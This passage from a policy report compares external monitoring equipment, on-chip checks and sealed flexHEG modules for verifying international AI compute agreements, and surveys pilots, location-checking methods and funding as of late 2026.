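The strongest reason to start with external equipment is that it can work with chips operators already own, including our A100s. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *Verification for International AI Governance* estimates that external devices might take as little as several months of focused work, while new features inside chips would take several years to design and spread. Taps and meters can also be simple enough for both sides to inspect, and older factories can make them. A leading AI chip is far harder to inspect, and a flaw in its hardware may be impossible to repair.

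External equipment has two main drawbacks. It is hard to scale, because precise readings might require a device for every chip, or millions in total. Some of the most useful data also travels between accelerators over proprietary connections, which can't be tapped without redesigning the hardware around the chips. External equipment also always leaves some uncertainty, because a verifier has to infer from outside what the chips did. That uncertainty may be acceptable while a dangerous model needs a huge amount of computing. If better algorithms cut the requirement to a tenth, an amount of unexplained computing that was once harmless might be enough for such a model.

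Checks built into chips could be much more precise because the chip handles the code and data directly. Baker and colleagues think these checks could eventually have the smallest margins of error. They could also work where inspectors rarely go. But the verifier would have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer.

FlexHEGs, which seal a chip together with a second processor, are an intermediate option. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and fit it to chips already in use.

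External equipment seems the better place to start, since without it a verifier would have little to check for years. But work on new chips would have to begin at the same time, because they will take years to replace the old ones, and by then external evidence may be too imprecise.

### What is in use at the end of 2026

Companies already offer attested AI services, such as Meta's private processing for WhatsApp, but these do not show whether the company trained a forbidden model on other machines. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has also used confidential computing for AI safety evaluations, in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. A pilot between cooperating organisations tests whether the software works, but gives little evidence of how it would withstand an operator that wanted to cheat.

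Checking a chip's location can be simple if inspectors can visit it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also describes a remote method, in which servers at known locations time a chip's signed replies. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The method needs new chips or an added processor, and an operator that extracted the chip's private key could send the replies from somewhere else.

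Funding for sealed verification hardware is still small. Baker and colleagues report $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG research in 2024 and an expected $2–10 million more, announced in 2025, for a wider range of hardware mechanisms. Even at the high end, the total is less than half of the estimated $30 million cost of a mature prototype.

The laws and agreements mentioned in the first section do not yet depend on such hardware. The EU relies on figures that developers report, the US rule on overseas data centres concerns only who uses them, and no public text describes how either side would check compliance with the agreement between Presidents Trump and Xi.
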